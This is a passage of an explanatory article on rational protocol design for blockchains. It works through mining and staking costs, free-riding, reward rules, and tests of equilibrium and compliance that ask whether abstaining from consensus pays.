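# Rational protocol design for blockchains: when abstaining from consensus pays

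## How blockchains pay for consensus, and why staying away is a choice

A blockchain is a record of transactions kept by many independent computers, with no bank or registrar in charge. The computers stay in agreement by following a consensus protocol, a set of rules that fixes which transactions enter the record and in what order. Bitcoin, which started in 2009, is the largest such system, and Ethereum is another large one. Following the rules costs money and nobody can force a participant to do it, so designers attach rewards to the work. Researchers study whether these rewards are enough when participants look after their own interests. One approach, rational protocol design, models security as a game between a protocol designer and a profit-seeking attacker. The simplest way to depart from the rules is to switch the software off or run it only some of the time, which researchers call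 abstaining.

### Ledger, blocks and forks

The record is a ledger, a list of who paid whom. Paper cash doesn't need a ledger, because a banknote can only be in one place at a time. A digital coin is data, so its owner can sign the same coin over to two people. The signature proves that the payer once owned the coin, but not that the payer hasn't already spent it. A bank solves this by checking every payment. Nakamoto argued in *Bitcoin* (2008) that without a bank, the only way to be sure that no earlier payment exists is to know of all payments, so participants must announce them publicly and agree on a single order.

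Blockchains record transactions in batches called blocks. Each block also contains a hash of the previous block, a short fingerprint computed from that block's contents. If somebody alters an old block, its fingerprint changes and every later link breaks. But the links only point backwards, so two people can attach different blocks to the same predecessor. This creates a fork, and while it lasts there are two versions of who owns what. Bitcoin resolves forks with the longest-chain rule, under which participants treat the longest branch as valid and build on its end. Eventually one branch pulls ahead and everyone moves to it. The blocks on the other branch no longer count, and their rewards are lost. A careful payee therefore waits until several more blocks have been added after the one containing the payment.

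### Who adds the next block, and at what cost

Anyone can download the Bitcoin code and connect as many computers as they like without giving a name, according to an article in ACM Queue. If each computer had one vote, whoever registered the most computers would control the ledger, so influence has to depend on something scarce.

Proof of work (PoW), which Bitcoin uses, requires computation. A participant, called a miner, assembles a block, adds an arbitrary number, computes the hash and checks whether the result falls below a target. If it doesn't, the miner tries another number. There is no shortcut to finding a winning number, but anyone can check one with a single computation. The winner publishes the block and collects newly created coins and users' transaction fees. The software adjusts the target periodically so that a block appears about every ten minutes, however many machines are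 running. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cryptocurrency Mining and the Electricity Sector* (2026), the reward began at 50 bitcoins a block, halves every 210,000 blocks, and has been 3.125 since April 2024.

A miner who wants twice as many blocks must make twice as many guesses, which takes twice the electricity on the same equipment. Neumueller, Pieters and colleagues surveyed 49 firms with nearly half of Bitcoin's computing power for the *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* (2025). Electricity made up over 80% of the firms' cash operating costs, at a median price of $45 per megawatt-hour. The report estimated the whole network's use at 138 terawatt-hours a year in June 2024. A preliminary Cambridge figure for December 2025, reported in TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Power Use Jumps 38% with Greener Energy Mix* (2026), is about 190 terawatt-hours a year.

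Whether to join in at all is a matter of arithmetic, and Kroll, Davey and Felten (2013), in *The Economics of Bitcoin Mining, or Bitcoin in the Presence of Adversaries*, wrote it in one line. Suppose a block takes *G* guesses on average and pays *V* dollars, and a machine makes *P* guesses a second at a cost of *C* dollars a second. Mining pays when

*PV / G* > *C*.

As long as this holds, more miners join, raising *G* until total spending on mining roughly equals total rewards. Recent figures fit this reasonably well. At 144 blocks a day and the early March 2026 price of about $71,000 per bitcoin, new coins were worth about $32 million a day. The electricity estimate for December 2025, at the surveyed median price, comes to $23 million a day, or up to $29 million with other cash costs. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different months and rely on firms that chose to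 answer a survey.

A miner can use the same inequality to decide when to stop. Surveyed firms reported that they held back 888 gigawatt-hours of consumption during 2023, and the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Methodology* for its Bitcoin electricity index assumes that miners run only profitable hardware. NewsBTC's *Bitcoin Mining Difficulty Falls 9.13%, Giving Active Miners Some Breathing Room* (2026) reported that Bitcoin's difficulty setting fell by 9.13% on 14 November 2026. The software lowers that setting only when blocks have been arriving too slowly, so active mining power had fallen to about 9% below what the old setting required. Three weeks later, Belov's *Bitcoin Miners Face Record Pressure With Hashprice Below $20* (2026) described record pressure on revenue, with some machines losing money.

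Ethereum worked in much the same way until September 2022, when it switched to proof of stake (PoS), in which the scarce resource is the system's own currency, ether. According to Ethereum's documentation, *Proof-of-stake (PoS)*, a participant becomes a validator by depositing 32 ether and running three pieces of software. Time is divided into 12-second slots, and 32 slots make an epoch. In each slot, the protocol randomly picks one validator to propose a block and a committee of others to vote on it. Every active validator votes once per epoch.

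Unlike Bitcoin's longest-chain rule, the votes can make a block final, meaning that nobody can reverse it without enormous loss. eth2book's *Part 2*, a technical handbook on Ethereum, explains that participants can tell when a majority has voted because all validators have put down a deposit, which makes the complete list of them public. The first block of each epoch serves as a checkpoint. When validators with two-thirds of all deposited ether have voted for a link between two checkpoints, the earlier one becomes final. Two conflicting final checkpoints would each need votes from two-thirds of the deposits, so validators with at least a third of the deposits (2/3 + 2/3 − 1 = 1/3) would have voted for both. Those validators would be slashed for signing contradictory votes, losing part or all of their deposits.

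A validator's running costs depend little on the size of its stake. The consumer guide Coin Bureau models a home validator with $1,200 of equipment, $180 a year in operating expenses and $300 a year in depreciation. The reward on a 32-ether deposit is about 0.88 ether, or $1,963, and costs take about 24% of it. But one machine can host hundreds or thousands of validators, according to eth2book. With ten deposits on the same equipment, rewards rise tenfold while the $480 in annual costs barely changes, so costs fall to about 2.4% of rewards. A miner who switches off saves most of the cash cost of mining, while a home validator who does so saves at most $180 a year and some trouble.

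### The honest majority

Computer scientists have long known how to prove that a group of machines will agree even if some of them fail. They assume that at most a certain fraction of the machines misbehave, however they do so, and show that the rest still reach the same result. Nakamoto argued similarly that the ledger is safe as long as honest participants control more computing power than any cooperating group of attackers. Cryptographers later turned this argument into theorems. In *But Why Does It Work?*, Badertscher, Garay and colleagues (2018) summarize these results as showing that Bitcoin is secure only if honest miners hold most of the computing power. They then ask why this condition should hold in practice.

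A bank that runs its own servers can reasonably assume that each machine follows the software the bank installed unless it has broken down or been taken over by an intruder. In *Blockchain Nash Dynamics and the Pursuit of Compliance* (2022), Karakostas, Kiayias and Zacharias observe that taking part in an open network is voluntary and the code is open, so any participant can modify it and keep running the altered version. Their list of undesirable adjustments includes running the software intermittently and extending several versions of the ledger at once. Kroll and colleagues write that "None of the rules of Bitcoin are self-executing", so a rule holds only if people have reason to follow it.

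Absent parties do not fit neatly into a division between honest parties and attackers. *Bitcoin Security under Temporary Dishonest Majority* (2019) therefore uses three categories: corrupted, alert, and "sleepy", which means honest but offline. This counts the parties correctly, since only the alert ones hold an attacker back. But the categories don't explain why a party is offline, and a party that stays offline because it is more profitable will not return when it is needed.

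Nakamoto's tables show how security weakens when honest miners leave. If an attacker has 10 units of computing power and honest miners have 90, a payee must wait for 5 further blocks to bring the risk of a reversed payment below 0.1%. If honest miners with 50 of those 90 units leave, the attacker holds 20% of the remaining power without buying any more, and the wait rises to 11 blocks. With only 15 honest units left, the wait is 89 blocks, and once honest power is no greater than the attacker's, no wait is long enough. In *SoK* (2020), a survey of game-theoretic tools for cryptocurrencies, Azouvi and Hicks cite a price of about $670,000 for control of half of Bitcoin's power for one hour in May 2019, and note that the power needed shrinks as unprofitable miners leave. Kroll and colleagues feared a "death spiral" in which a falling price drives miners away, the weaker network loses the public's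 confidence, and the price falls again.

A system that relies on votes can also stall. If validators with more than a third of the deposits stay away, the others cannot reach the two-thirds needed to make blocks final. A protocol that adds no block without such a vote then loses liveness, the guarantee that new transactions keep being recorded. Ethereum keeps producing blocks, but after four epochs without finality it starts an "inactivity leak", which drains the deposits of validators that do not vote with the majority. If 40 of every 100 units of stake are offline, the leak has to shrink those 40 to 30 before the other 60 make up two-thirds of the total.

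### Sharing the cost of a common good

Game theory gives a precise way to ask why a majority would participate. A game consists of players, the strategies available to each, and each player's payoff for every combination of strategies.

Suppose two shopkeepers, Ana and Ben, both rely on one ledger. Each can run a server for it at a cost of 3 a month. Each running server makes the ledger more dependable, which is worth 2 a month to each of them, whoever pays for it. Each cell of the table lists Ana's payoff, then Ben's.

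| | Ben runs a server | Ben stays away |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana runs a server** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **Ana stays away** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

If Ben runs a server, Ana gets 1 by running one too and 2 by staying away. If Ben stays away, she gets −1 by running one and 0 by staying away. Staying away is better for her in both cases, and the same is true for Ben. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. The only equilibrium here is for both to stay away and get 0, though each would get 1 if both ran servers. Economists call this the free-rider problem: people can enjoy a common good without contributing to it, so too few contribute.

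The outcome depends on the benefits and on who receives rewards. If one server gave each shopkeeper the full benefit of 4 and a second added nothing, Ana would gain from running a server exactly when Ben did not (1 against 0), and in equilibrium one of them would run a server and the other would free-ride. Adding a reward of 2 to the original table for anyone who runs a server makes running one the better choice whatever the other shopkeeper does, by 3 to 2 if the other runs one and by 1 to 0 if not. Paying 2 to both shopkeepers whether or not they run a server raises every payoff by 2 and leaves the incentive to stay away unchanged.

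Bitcoin rewards only miners who produce blocks, which seems to encourage participation. Kroll and colleagues proved that if all miners follow the longest-chain rule, none gains by leaving it, because working on another branch produces blocks no faster and blocks on a losing branch earn nothing. But their proof lets miners choose only which branch to work on, and assumes that they mine and publish every block they find. A few months later, *Majority is not Enough* (Eyal and Sirer, 2013) showed that a colluding minority could earn more than its fair share by temporarily keeping new blocks secret. An equilibrium holds only against the strategies included in the analysis, so the analysis must also give miners the option not to mine.

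If a party can skip the work and lose nothing, is honest behaviour still an equilibrium? Here honest behaviour, or the honest strategy, means doing exactly what the protocol prescribes. Write *U* for a party's utility, the number it tries to make as large as possible. Honest behaviour by everyone is a Nash equilibrium only if, for each party,

*U*(take part, while all others take part) ≥ *U*(abstain, while all others take part).

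In a network of thousands, one party's absence hardly affects the ledger, so the benefit of a working ledger is nearly the same on both sides of the inequality and can be ignored. The comparison then depends on the party's own reward and cost. An Ethereum validator that stays away forgoes rewards. If it still received them all, the $180 a year that the home validator saves by switching off would be enough to break the inequality.

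## Writing down the game: strategies, costs and rewards

To work out whether abstaining pays, an analyst first has to model the protocol as a game by specifying who the players are, what each can do, how their messages travel, which blocks earn rewards and what the work costs. Any of these choices can change the answer. The 2022 model by Karakostas and colleagues is a good one to follow because it covers both PoW and PoS and includes abstaining as a strategy.

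### Parties, slots and strategies

The model has a fixed set of parties, and time is divided into slots. Each party has a power μ, its share of all the computing power (in PoW) or coins (in PoS), and these shares add up to 1. In every slot, each party wakes up, reads new transactions and messages, and acts.

A strategy is a complete set of rules for what a party does in each slot, given everything it has seen so far. A strategy profile lists one strategy for each party. *Blockchain Bribing Attacks and the Efficacy of Counterincentives* (Karakostas, Kiayias and Zacharias, 2024), a follow-up paper on bribery, adds that each party picks its strategy before the run starts. The party can still react to events, but only those it planned for, with rules such as "switch off if fewer than half of the last hundred slots have blocks". The set of parties is fixed, so nobody joins or leaves during the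 run.

The same profile can lead to many outcomes, because chance determines who wins the right to add a block and sometimes which messages arrive. A trace is the record of one complete run. A party's payoff for the profile is the average of its payoffs over all possible traces.

Suppose Clara owns 10% of the coins in a proof-of-stake system and takes part in a run of 1,000 slots. The protocol picks one leader at random for each slot, and each party's chance of being picked equals its share of the coins. Only the leader may add a block. Clara leads about 100 slots. Each block in the final chain pays 10 coins.

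### The network

In the model all messages pass through a router, which stands for the whole communication network. It collects every message sent during a slot and fixes the order and time of delivery. Karakostas and colleagues consider three properties that it might have:

- A synchronous router delivers every message by the end of the slot.
- A lossy router drops each message with probability *d*, and a dropped message reaches nobody.
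- A uniform router delivers messages in random order. This property can go together with either of the others.

Clara's income from the same honest work depends on which router the analyst chooses. With a synchronous router, all 100 of her blocks enter the final chain and she earns 1,000 coins. With a lossy router and *d* = 0.05, she loses five blocks on average and earns 950 coins. Now suppose the network is synchronous, but the protocol sometimes picks two leaders for one slot and the other parties keep whichever block arrives first. If 20 of Clara's 100 slots have a second leader and the arrival order is random, she loses about 10 blocks and earns about 900 coins. In the last two cases, she also has a reason to sign extra blocks, since one of them might get through where a single block would not.

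The lossy router models a network with random delays, in which users reject anything that arrives too late. The model is rough, because in real networks a delayed block usually reaches some participants in time but not others.

Many protocols have security proofs for a weaker setting called partial synchrony, in which an attacker can delay all messages until some unknown moment, after which the network delivers them on time. In the bribery paper, Karakostas and colleagues explain that they cannot use this setting because an attacker who delays every block until that moment also delays the rewards. Since nobody knows when the moment will come, nobody can compute even a lower limit on what honest work will earn, so the strategies cannot be compared. They therefore assume a synchronous network. Results that rely on this assumption cover normal operation but not how people behave during a long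 outage.

### The oracle and the observer

A party sends queries to an oracle, a black box that supplies what it needs to make a block. In PoW, a query is one guess at a winning hash, and each guess succeeds independently with the same small probability. Suppose all miners together make 1,000 guesses a slot and one guess in 10,000 succeeds. The network then finds a block every ten slots on average, and a miner with 10% of the power finds one every hundred slots.

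In PoS, a query is a request for a signature, and the signature is valid only if the party leads the current slot and asks in time. When Clara leads a slot, she can make as many queries as she likes and get a valid block each time, but these blocks compete for the same place in the chain because the protocol accepts only one block per slot. In mining, by contrast, extra guesses find more blocks that can follow one another.

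The analyst can define both abstaining and cost by counting queries, but this measure leaves out all other work. A validator that checks every transaction before signing makes the same number of queries as one that signs whatever it receives, so the model cannot represent a party that saves money by skipping the checks.

The model also needs a rule for which blocks earn rewards, because participants disagree about the chain during a fork. Karakostas and colleagues use an observer, an imaginary user who is always online and runs the protocol but never makes a block. At the end of the run, the observer outputs one chain, typically the longest valid one, and the analyst counts each party's blocks in it. If several chains tie for longest, the observer picks one at random or by order of arrival. Real systems pay rewards as they run, and participants can spend them long before any final count.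 The observer still captures the most important fact here, that a block on a losing branch earns nothing.

### Ways of staying away

A party can abstain by never signing up, by signing up and then doing nothing, or by working only some of the time. All three save the party effort, but they harm everyone else in different ways.

Suppose holders own 100 units of stake, and a block needs votes from two-thirds of the registered stake. Holders with 40 units decide not to take part. If they never register, the registered total is 60, a block needs 40 votes, and the system runs normally. But an attack becomes cheaper, because withholding about a third of the registered stake is enough to stop new blocks, and a third is now 20 units instead of about 33. If the same holders register and then don't vote, a block needs about 67 votes and only 60 units are voting, so the system stalls without any attacker.

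The model represents parties who stay silent better than holders who never register. Its parties hold all the power from the start, so Clara's coins count towards the total whether or not she ever runs the software. This fits a system in which coin owners are automatically entered in the lottery for leadership. It doesn't fit Ethereum well, because holders who make no deposit are not on the list of validators. To study the decision to register, an analyst has to add a step, before the run, in which holders choose whether to become parties.

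PoW has no list of participants that would show who is absent. Karakostas and colleagues point out that a PoS ledger records each party's power even if the party does nothing, whereas a miner's power shows only once its machines run. A miner can hide some of that power by making fewer guesses. Other participants can't tell a miner who never plugged in a machine from one who unplugged it last week.

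People also take part intermittently for reasons that have little to do with saving money. An operator might keep a backup machine in case the main one fails. But if both run at once they can sign conflicting blocks, and on a system with slashing the operator then loses money. An operator who avoids this risk by running a single machine goes offline whenever the connection drops. Karakostas and colleagues warn that penalties can thus push participants away from good practice, or keep them from joining. In the model, machines never crash and every party is awake in every slot, so an analyst can represent an outage only as a strategy the party chose.

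### Testing for abstention

To state exactly what counts as misbehaviour, Karakostas and colleagues use an infraction predicate. This is a function that takes a trace and a party and gives 1 if the party deviated in one particular way during that run, and 0 otherwise. Any such function has to meet one condition: it must give 0 for a party that follows the protocol, in every possible trace. The reverse need not hold, so a party can score 0 and still be dishonest in some other way. They define two main predicates:

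- **Abstaining:** 1 if there is a slot in which the party makes no query to the oracle.
- **Conflicting blocks:** 1 if the party made two different valid blocks at the same height in the chain.

A miner who finds a block and keeps it secret still queries the oracle in every slot and never makes two blocks at one height, so the miner scores 0 on both measures. Eyal and Sirer's selfish mining attack therefore passes this test.

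The abstaining predicate works for honest miners, who guess in every slot, but not for Clara. In the PoS protocol that the paper analyses, the leader of a slot makes a signing query. Clara leads about 100 of the 1,000 slots and has nothing to sign in the other 900, so she scores 1 and counts as abstaining even when she is honest. She scores 0 only if she happens to lead all 1,000 slots, which has probability 0.1 to the power of 1,000. Even over just ten slots, an honest party with 49% of the coins leads every slot only about 0.08% of the time. Read literally, then, the predicate breaks the condition that honest parties score 0.

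The extended version of the paper, which contains the proofs, repeats the definition and makes the clash sharper by specifying that a party queries the signing oracle only if it leads the slot. Its bound on the gain from abstaining sets an honest party's expected cost at μ times the number of slots times the price of a query, so Clara pays for her 100 slots and not for the other 900. Yet the proof still treats honest parties as never abstaining.

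One natural way to repair the definition is to look only at slots that the party leads, so that Clara abstains if she leads some slot and makes no query in it. Another is to have every party query the oracle in every slot, and have the oracle reject those that don't lead. The second repair keeps the definition's wording but raises the cost of honest play. If a query costs 2 coins, honest Clara pays 2,000 coins instead of 200, which is twice what her blocks earn. The first repair is the better reading for PoS. It agrees with the paper's cost formula, and the paper's argument about abstaining still works, because a party that doesn't abstain must make at least one query in each slot it leads. In protocols with voting committees, slots in which a party has a vote to cast should count too.

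An analyst has to decide how many missed slots count as abstaining. In the bribery paper, Karakostas and colleagues attach a time window to each predicate. A party satisfies the predicate for signing conflicting blocks if it does so once in the window, but it satisfies the predicate for censoring a transaction (refusing to let it into the ledger) only if it does so in every slot of the window. The paper assumes windows long enough for a party to get a chance to act. An analyst can choose a window and a condition for abstaining in the same way, and the table shows the result for Clara if the window is the whole run.

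| What Clara does | Any slot without a query | Any slot she leads without a query | No query in any slot she leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works honestly | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Misses one of her 100 turns | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Works half of her turns | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Stays silent throughout | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The middle column scores a single missed turn the same as total silence. That works for deciding whether any lapse pays, but it is a poor measure of harm. In PoW, the predicate instead understates abstention, because a miner who switches off 99 of 100 machines still makes guesses in every slot and scores 0. Karakostas and colleagues suggest, as future work, predicates that account for the number of guesses.

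### Paying for blocks or paying for coins

Under block-proportional rewards, a party's pay rises with the number of its blocks in the observer's chain. In the general definition, the protocol hands out a total amount, the parties' shares of it add up to 1, and a party with more blocks gets a larger share than a party with fewer. The simplest case is a fixed payment *R* per block. If *M* is the number of the party's blocks in the chain, then

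reward = *M* · *R*.

The general definition is broader than its name suggests. Suppose three parties have 6, 3 and 1 blocks. Paying in strict proportion gives them 60%, 30% and 10%. Paying by the square of the number of blocks gives them about 78%, 20% and 2%, which also satisfies the definition. But the two smaller parties would then gain by posing as one, since their 4 blocks would earn about 31% together, compared with 22% separately. The paper cites a theorem that, for a single block, paying each party in proportion to its power is the only rule with a set of desirable properties, including that nobody gains by splitting into several identities or by merging with others.

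Under stake-only rewards, which the paper calls resource-proportional, pay depends on the party's power alone. If the total is *T* and ξ(μ) is the share that goes to a party with power μ, then

reward = ξ(μ) · *T* if the run produces at least one block, and 0 otherwise.

The shares again add up to 1, and in practice ξ(μ) is usually μ. If Clara has 10% of the coins and *T* = 10,000, she gets 1,000 whether she signs 100 blocks or none, as long as somebody makes a block. The rule needs a public record of everyone's power, which a PoS ledger provides but PoW lacks.

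Real systems often fall between the two. When the blockchain Cardano ran a test network with real incentives in December 2019, each pool of stakeholders received its share according to performance, measured as the number of blocks it made compared with the number expected from its stake. A pool that missed a tenth of its turns could expect to lose about a tenth of its pay. Both pure rules also ignore votes. In a protocol with committees, a rule that pays only for making blocks gives members nothing for voting on other people's blocks, which is most of the work that keeps the ledger safe. The formula with a fixed *R* also leaves out transaction fees, which make some blocks worth more than others.

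### What the work costs

Karakostas and colleagues assume that cost is proportional to the number of queries. If a party makes *t* queries in a run and each costs λ, then

cost = *t* · λ,

and a party that makes no queries pays nothing. They have electricity in mind. Equipment is free, and so is everything else a node does, such as reading and passing on messages.

Leaving out the price of the machines is a sensible simplification for a miner deciding whether to switch off, because that miner has already paid for them. The price does matter to somebody who hasn't bought a machine yet, so the model is less suited to people deciding whether to start mining.

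For PoS the assumption is harder to defend because running costs hardly depend on stake, as with the home validator. The paper notes this and gives the example of a professional-quality Cardano node, which cost about $180 a month in January 2022. But under the per-query formula, a party with ten times the coins signs ten times as many blocks and pays ten times as much.

Whether a model charges per query or a flat cost can change whether a party should take part. Suppose a query costs 2 coins, so Clara's 100 queries cost 200. Dev owns 1% of the coins, leads 10 slots and earns 100 coins in block rewards. Under the per-query cost, he pays 20 and keeps 80. If running a node instead costs a flat 200 however many blocks it signs, Clara's profit is unchanged, but Dev loses 100 coins by taking part. Only a party with more than 2% of the coins makes a profit at that flat cost. An analysis that charges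 per query will therefore tend to find that small holders take part when they are in fact better off abstaining, even under rewards that pay only for blocks.

### Reward, profit and relative profit

Karakostas and colleagues use three versions of utility. E[ ] is the average over all chance events in a run, with the network held fixed.

- Reward is E[reward]. It ignores cost.
- Profit is E[reward] − E[cost].
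- Relative profit is (E[reward] − E[cost]) / E[total rewards of all parties], or 0 if the total is 0.

Relative profit is a party's rewards minus its costs, divided by all parties' total rewards. It extends an older measure, the party's share of all rewards. The denominator is total rewards because total profit can be negative, which would make the ratio meaningless.

An example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose all other parties stay honest and the network is synchronous. Clara can work honestly, stay silent for the whole run, or attempt an attack that pushes 50 of the other parties' blocks out of the final chain but loses 2 of her own, which she has already paid to sign. The attack is made up, but selfish signing, a strategy the paper analyses, also works by discarding other people's blocks. Each query costs 2 coins, each block pays 10, and stake-only rewards total 10,000.

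| Clara's strategy | Reward | Profit | Relative profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pay per block* | | | |
| Honest | 1,000 | 800 | 8.0% |
| Silent | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Attack | 980 | 780 | 8.2% |
| *Stake-only pay* | | | |
| Honest | 1,000 | 800 | 8.0% |
| Silent | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10.0% |
| Attack | 1,000 | 800 | 8.0% |

With pay per block, staying silent is the worst strategy on every measure. The attack leaves Clara with 780 coins instead of 800, so an analyst who uses reward or profit would expect her not to attack. But it also cuts the total from 10,000 coins to 9,480, which raises her share from 8% to about 8.2%. An analyst who uses relative profit would therefore expect her to attack.

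With stake-only pay, all three strategies earn the same reward, so by the first measure Clara has no reason to prefer working or abstaining. Once her costs are counted, abstaining is better by the 200 coins she saves. Karakostas and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Relative profit ranks the strategies in the same order, because it divides by the total reward, which is always 10,000 as long as somebody makes a block.

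The ranking of silence also depends on the cost of a query. If that cost rises from 2 to 12 coins, more than a block pays, honest Clara still has a reward of 1,000 under pay per block, but her profit is −200 and her relative profit is −2%. Silence gives 0 on all three measures, so it is now the worst choice by reward and the best by profit. A proof that a protocol is stable "with respect to reward" therefore doesn't show whether anyone will run it, and it helps to look for the cost term first when reading one.

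Profit is the natural measure for a party whose expenses are in ordinary money. Relative profit suits a party that cares how it compares with its rivals. It also suits a system like Bitcoin, where producing fewer blocks eventually makes mining easier, so that a larger share of blocks earns more coins per day. The model keeps mining difficulty fixed, so relative profit only approximates this effect.

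All three measures are averages, so the model assumes that the parties are indifferent to risk. A holder with 0.1% of the coins expects to lead one of every 1,000 slots, but has a 37% chance of leading none of them. Someone who needs a steady income might stop participating for that reason, even though the expected profit is positive. The measures also count only ledger rewards and query costs, leaving the price of the coin and any outside payments to extensions of the model.

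In the bribery paper, Karakostas and colleagues instead use a utility that includes bribes and the market value of the coins a party already holds, so a party that helps to wreck the system reduces the value of its own coins. The utility leaves out operating costs, which suits their question of whether an attacker can buy enough parties to break the ledger. But a party in that model saves nothing by switching off its machine, so studying abstention would require adding those costs.

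## Testing whether honest behaviour is stable

An analyst who can compute a party's utility for each strategy must still choose a test for stability. One test is whether honest behaviour is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no party can gain by deviating alone. Suppose everyone else works honestly, and the protocol pays a party 100 coins a month whether or not it works, as long as somebody keeps the ledger running. If running the software costs nothing, the party earns 100 coins either way, so honest behaviour is a Nash equilibrium. If running the software costs 10 coins a month, the party keeps 90 by working and 100 by abstaining, so honest behaviour is no longer an equilibrium.

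Many analyses use a more tolerant test, the ε-Nash equilibrium, in which no party can gain more than ε by changing only its own strategy. With ε = 15, honest behaviour passes again even though a party would still gain 10 by staying away.

### Ties

An equilibrium is strict if every party would lose by switching to anything else, and weak if some party could switch without losing. *Sequential Rationality in Cryptographic Protocols* (2010) covers both kinds with one condition:

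*U*(honest) ≥ *U*(any other strategy) − ε.

Setting ε to zero gives the ordinary Nash equilibrium, and a negative ε gives a strict one. If the protocol paid only parties that work, a party would earn 90 by working and nothing by staying away, so the condition would hold even with ε = −90. This negative value is a safety margin, since somebody would have to pay the party more than 90 to keep it away.

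With no running cost and the same pay for everyone, the margin is zero, and honest behaviour depends on what indifferent parties do. Some models, such as the one in *Playing the SMR Game with Existential Honesty* (Avarikioti, Sofikitis and Stefo, 2026), assume that an indifferent validator follows the protocol. But any payment breaks the tie. In the same paper, validators who have already withdrawn their deposits have nothing to lose by signing a false history, so they sell their signatures for any positive amount. *Too Late to Slash* (2026) contains a similar calculation for validators who coordinate to sign conflicting blocks. Once enough others have joined, a validator gains a small positive amount by joining and nothing by staying honest, so honesty is no longer its best response.

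It also helps to compare the tied strategies when other parties behave differently. One strategy weakly dominates another if it never does worse, whatever the others do, and sometimes does better. *Rational Secret Sharing and Multiparty Computation* (Halpern and Teague, 2004) gives an example in which three people each hold a share of a secret, and any two shares reveal it. Each person wants to learn the secret and, as a second priority, wants few others to learn it. Broadcasting is an equilibrium. If all three broadcast their shares, nobody gains by keeping quiet, because the other two shares are enough for everyone to learn the secret. But if only one other person broadcasts, someone who keeps quiet learns the secret while the broadcaster does not. Keeping quiet weakly dominates broadcasting, so Halpern and Teague expect rational people to send nothing.

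In the blockchain example, working honestly weakly dominates staying away when there is no running cost. If everyone else is offline, a party that works still produces a block and collects 100, while a party that stays away gets nothing. In all other cases the two do equally well. With a running cost of 10, neither choice dominates. Staying away is better by 10 if anybody else works, and working is better by 90 if nobody does, so the best choice depends on what the party expects the others to do.

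### Choosing ε

A large enough ε makes any protocol pass, so the analyst has to give a reason for its value. Cryptographers usually take ε to be negligible, meaning that it shrinks towards zero extremely fast as the system's keys get longer. Sometimes the model itself supplies the number. For stake-only rewards with no running costs, Karakostas and colleagues prove that honest behaviour is an ε-Nash equilibrium with

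ε = α · (the largest party's pay),

where α is the probability that no block appears when everyone is honest. Honest parties collect their pay except with probability α, and no deviation can do better than collecting it every time. If the largest party is due 3,000 coins and α is one in a billion, ε is 0.000003 coins. Few people would object to ignoring that.

A running cost of 10 coins doesn't shrink as keys get longer. To ignore it, an analyst has to claim that people won't bother to change strategy to save 10 coins. This can be reasonable, and *Near Rationality and Competitive Equilibria in Networked Systems* uses ε-equilibria for cases in which observed behaviour differs from what a Nash equilibrium predicts. But how plausible the claim is depends on the deviation. Modifying the software takes skill and time, at least until someone publishes a version others can download, while switching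 off a machine takes almost no effort.

The result also depends on the length of the run and the size of the party. With ε = 15, a saving of 10 coins a month passes the test if the run lasts one month and fails if it lasts two. A small holder that is due only 5 coins a month and has the same running cost of 10 loses 5 coins by working and keeps 5 by staying away. Its gain from staying away is 10, so working passes a one-month test even though it loses the holder money. *Approximate Congestion Games for Load Balancing in Distributed Environment* (2013) instead measures gains in proportion, and counts a switch only if it cuts a player's cost by more than a given fraction. In proportional terms, the party that earns 90 gains 11% by leaving, and the small holder gains 200% of the amount it was losing.

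An analyst can avoid most of this argument by reporting the largest gain any party can make by deviating. Honest behaviour is an ε-Nash equilibrium exactly when ε is at least that gain. In the opening example the largest gain is 10 coins a month, and readers can judge whether that would tempt anyone.

### Compliance

An ε-Nash test only looks at the first departure from honest play. It gives the same verdict whether that departure is harmless or dangerous, and doesn't show how the other parties respond. Karakostas and colleagues therefore follow the switches further, using a property they call compliance. They define it in four steps:

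1. **Direct reachability.** One party changes its strategy while the others keep theirs. The new profile is directly reachable if the party gains more than ε and its new strategy is a best response, meaning that no other strategy would earn it more against what the others are doing.
2. **Reachability.** A profile is reachable if a chain of such switches leads to it. Different parties can make the switches, one at a time.
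3. **The cone.** The cone contains the all-honest profile and every profile reachable from it.
4. **Compliance.** A strategy complies with an infraction predicate *X* if *X* gives 0 in every possible run in which a party uses that strategy. The protocol is (ε, *X*)-compliant if every profile in the cone consists only of strategies that comply with *X*.

A map can show each profile as a dot and each profitable switch as an arrow. Researchers who study such maps usually ask whether the arrows lead to an equilibrium, which is often extremely hard to compute. Karakostas and colleagues ask only whether any route from all-honest play reaches an infraction. They don't fix who moves first, so the cone of reachable profiles covers every possible order of moves. Raising ε removes arrows, so it can only shrink the cone.

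A compliant protocol may still not be an equilibrium, because parties may switch to behaviour that the infraction doesn't cover. An analyst might show that no chain of switches leads to abstaining, and then check whether the ledger survives the worst of the remaining behaviour. But a compliance result means little unless we know which infraction was tested, since every protocol is compliant if the infraction always scores 0.

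Karakostas and colleagues prove that a protocol is an ε-Nash equilibrium exactly when it is (ε, *X*)-compliant for every infraction *X*. The forward direction has a short proof. If honest behaviour is an ε-Nash equilibrium, no party can gain more than ε by switching strategy, so no arrow leaves the all-honest profile and the cone contains only that profile. Every infraction *X* assigns honest parties 0, so the protocol is compliant for every *X*.

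The other direction uses the strictest possible infraction, which scores 1 for any departure from the protocol. If a protocol complies with it, the protocol's cone contains only the all-honest profile. But if some party could gain more than ε by deviating, its best response would gain at least as much, so an arrow would lead out of that profile and the cone would contain another one. Therefore no party can gain more than ε by deviating.

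The proof picks a best response without showing that one exists. Suppose a party collects 100 coins if it works for any part of the month, however short, and a full month of work costs 10. Working for a fraction *x* of the month leaves 100 − 10*x*, so working less always leaves more, but not working at all brings nothing. No strategy is therefore best, and no arrow leaves the all-honest profile. By the definition, the protocol would count as compliant whatever the infraction, though the party can gain almost 10 coins by hardly working. Real protocols avoid this because time comes in whole slots. In a run of 1,000 slots, working for one slot is a best response. The theorem holds whenever best responses exist, as they do if each party has finitely many strategies.

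Counting only best responses can also miss a profitable deviation when another deviation earns more. Suppose honest work earns 90, signing conflicting blocks earns 95 and staying away earns 100. The party's best response is to stay away, so the protocol may pass the compliance test for conflicting blocks. If the designer then stops paying absent parties, staying away earns 0, signing conflicting blocks becomes the best response, and the protocol fails that test. An analyst should therefore rerun every test after each change to the rewards.

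### Three holders

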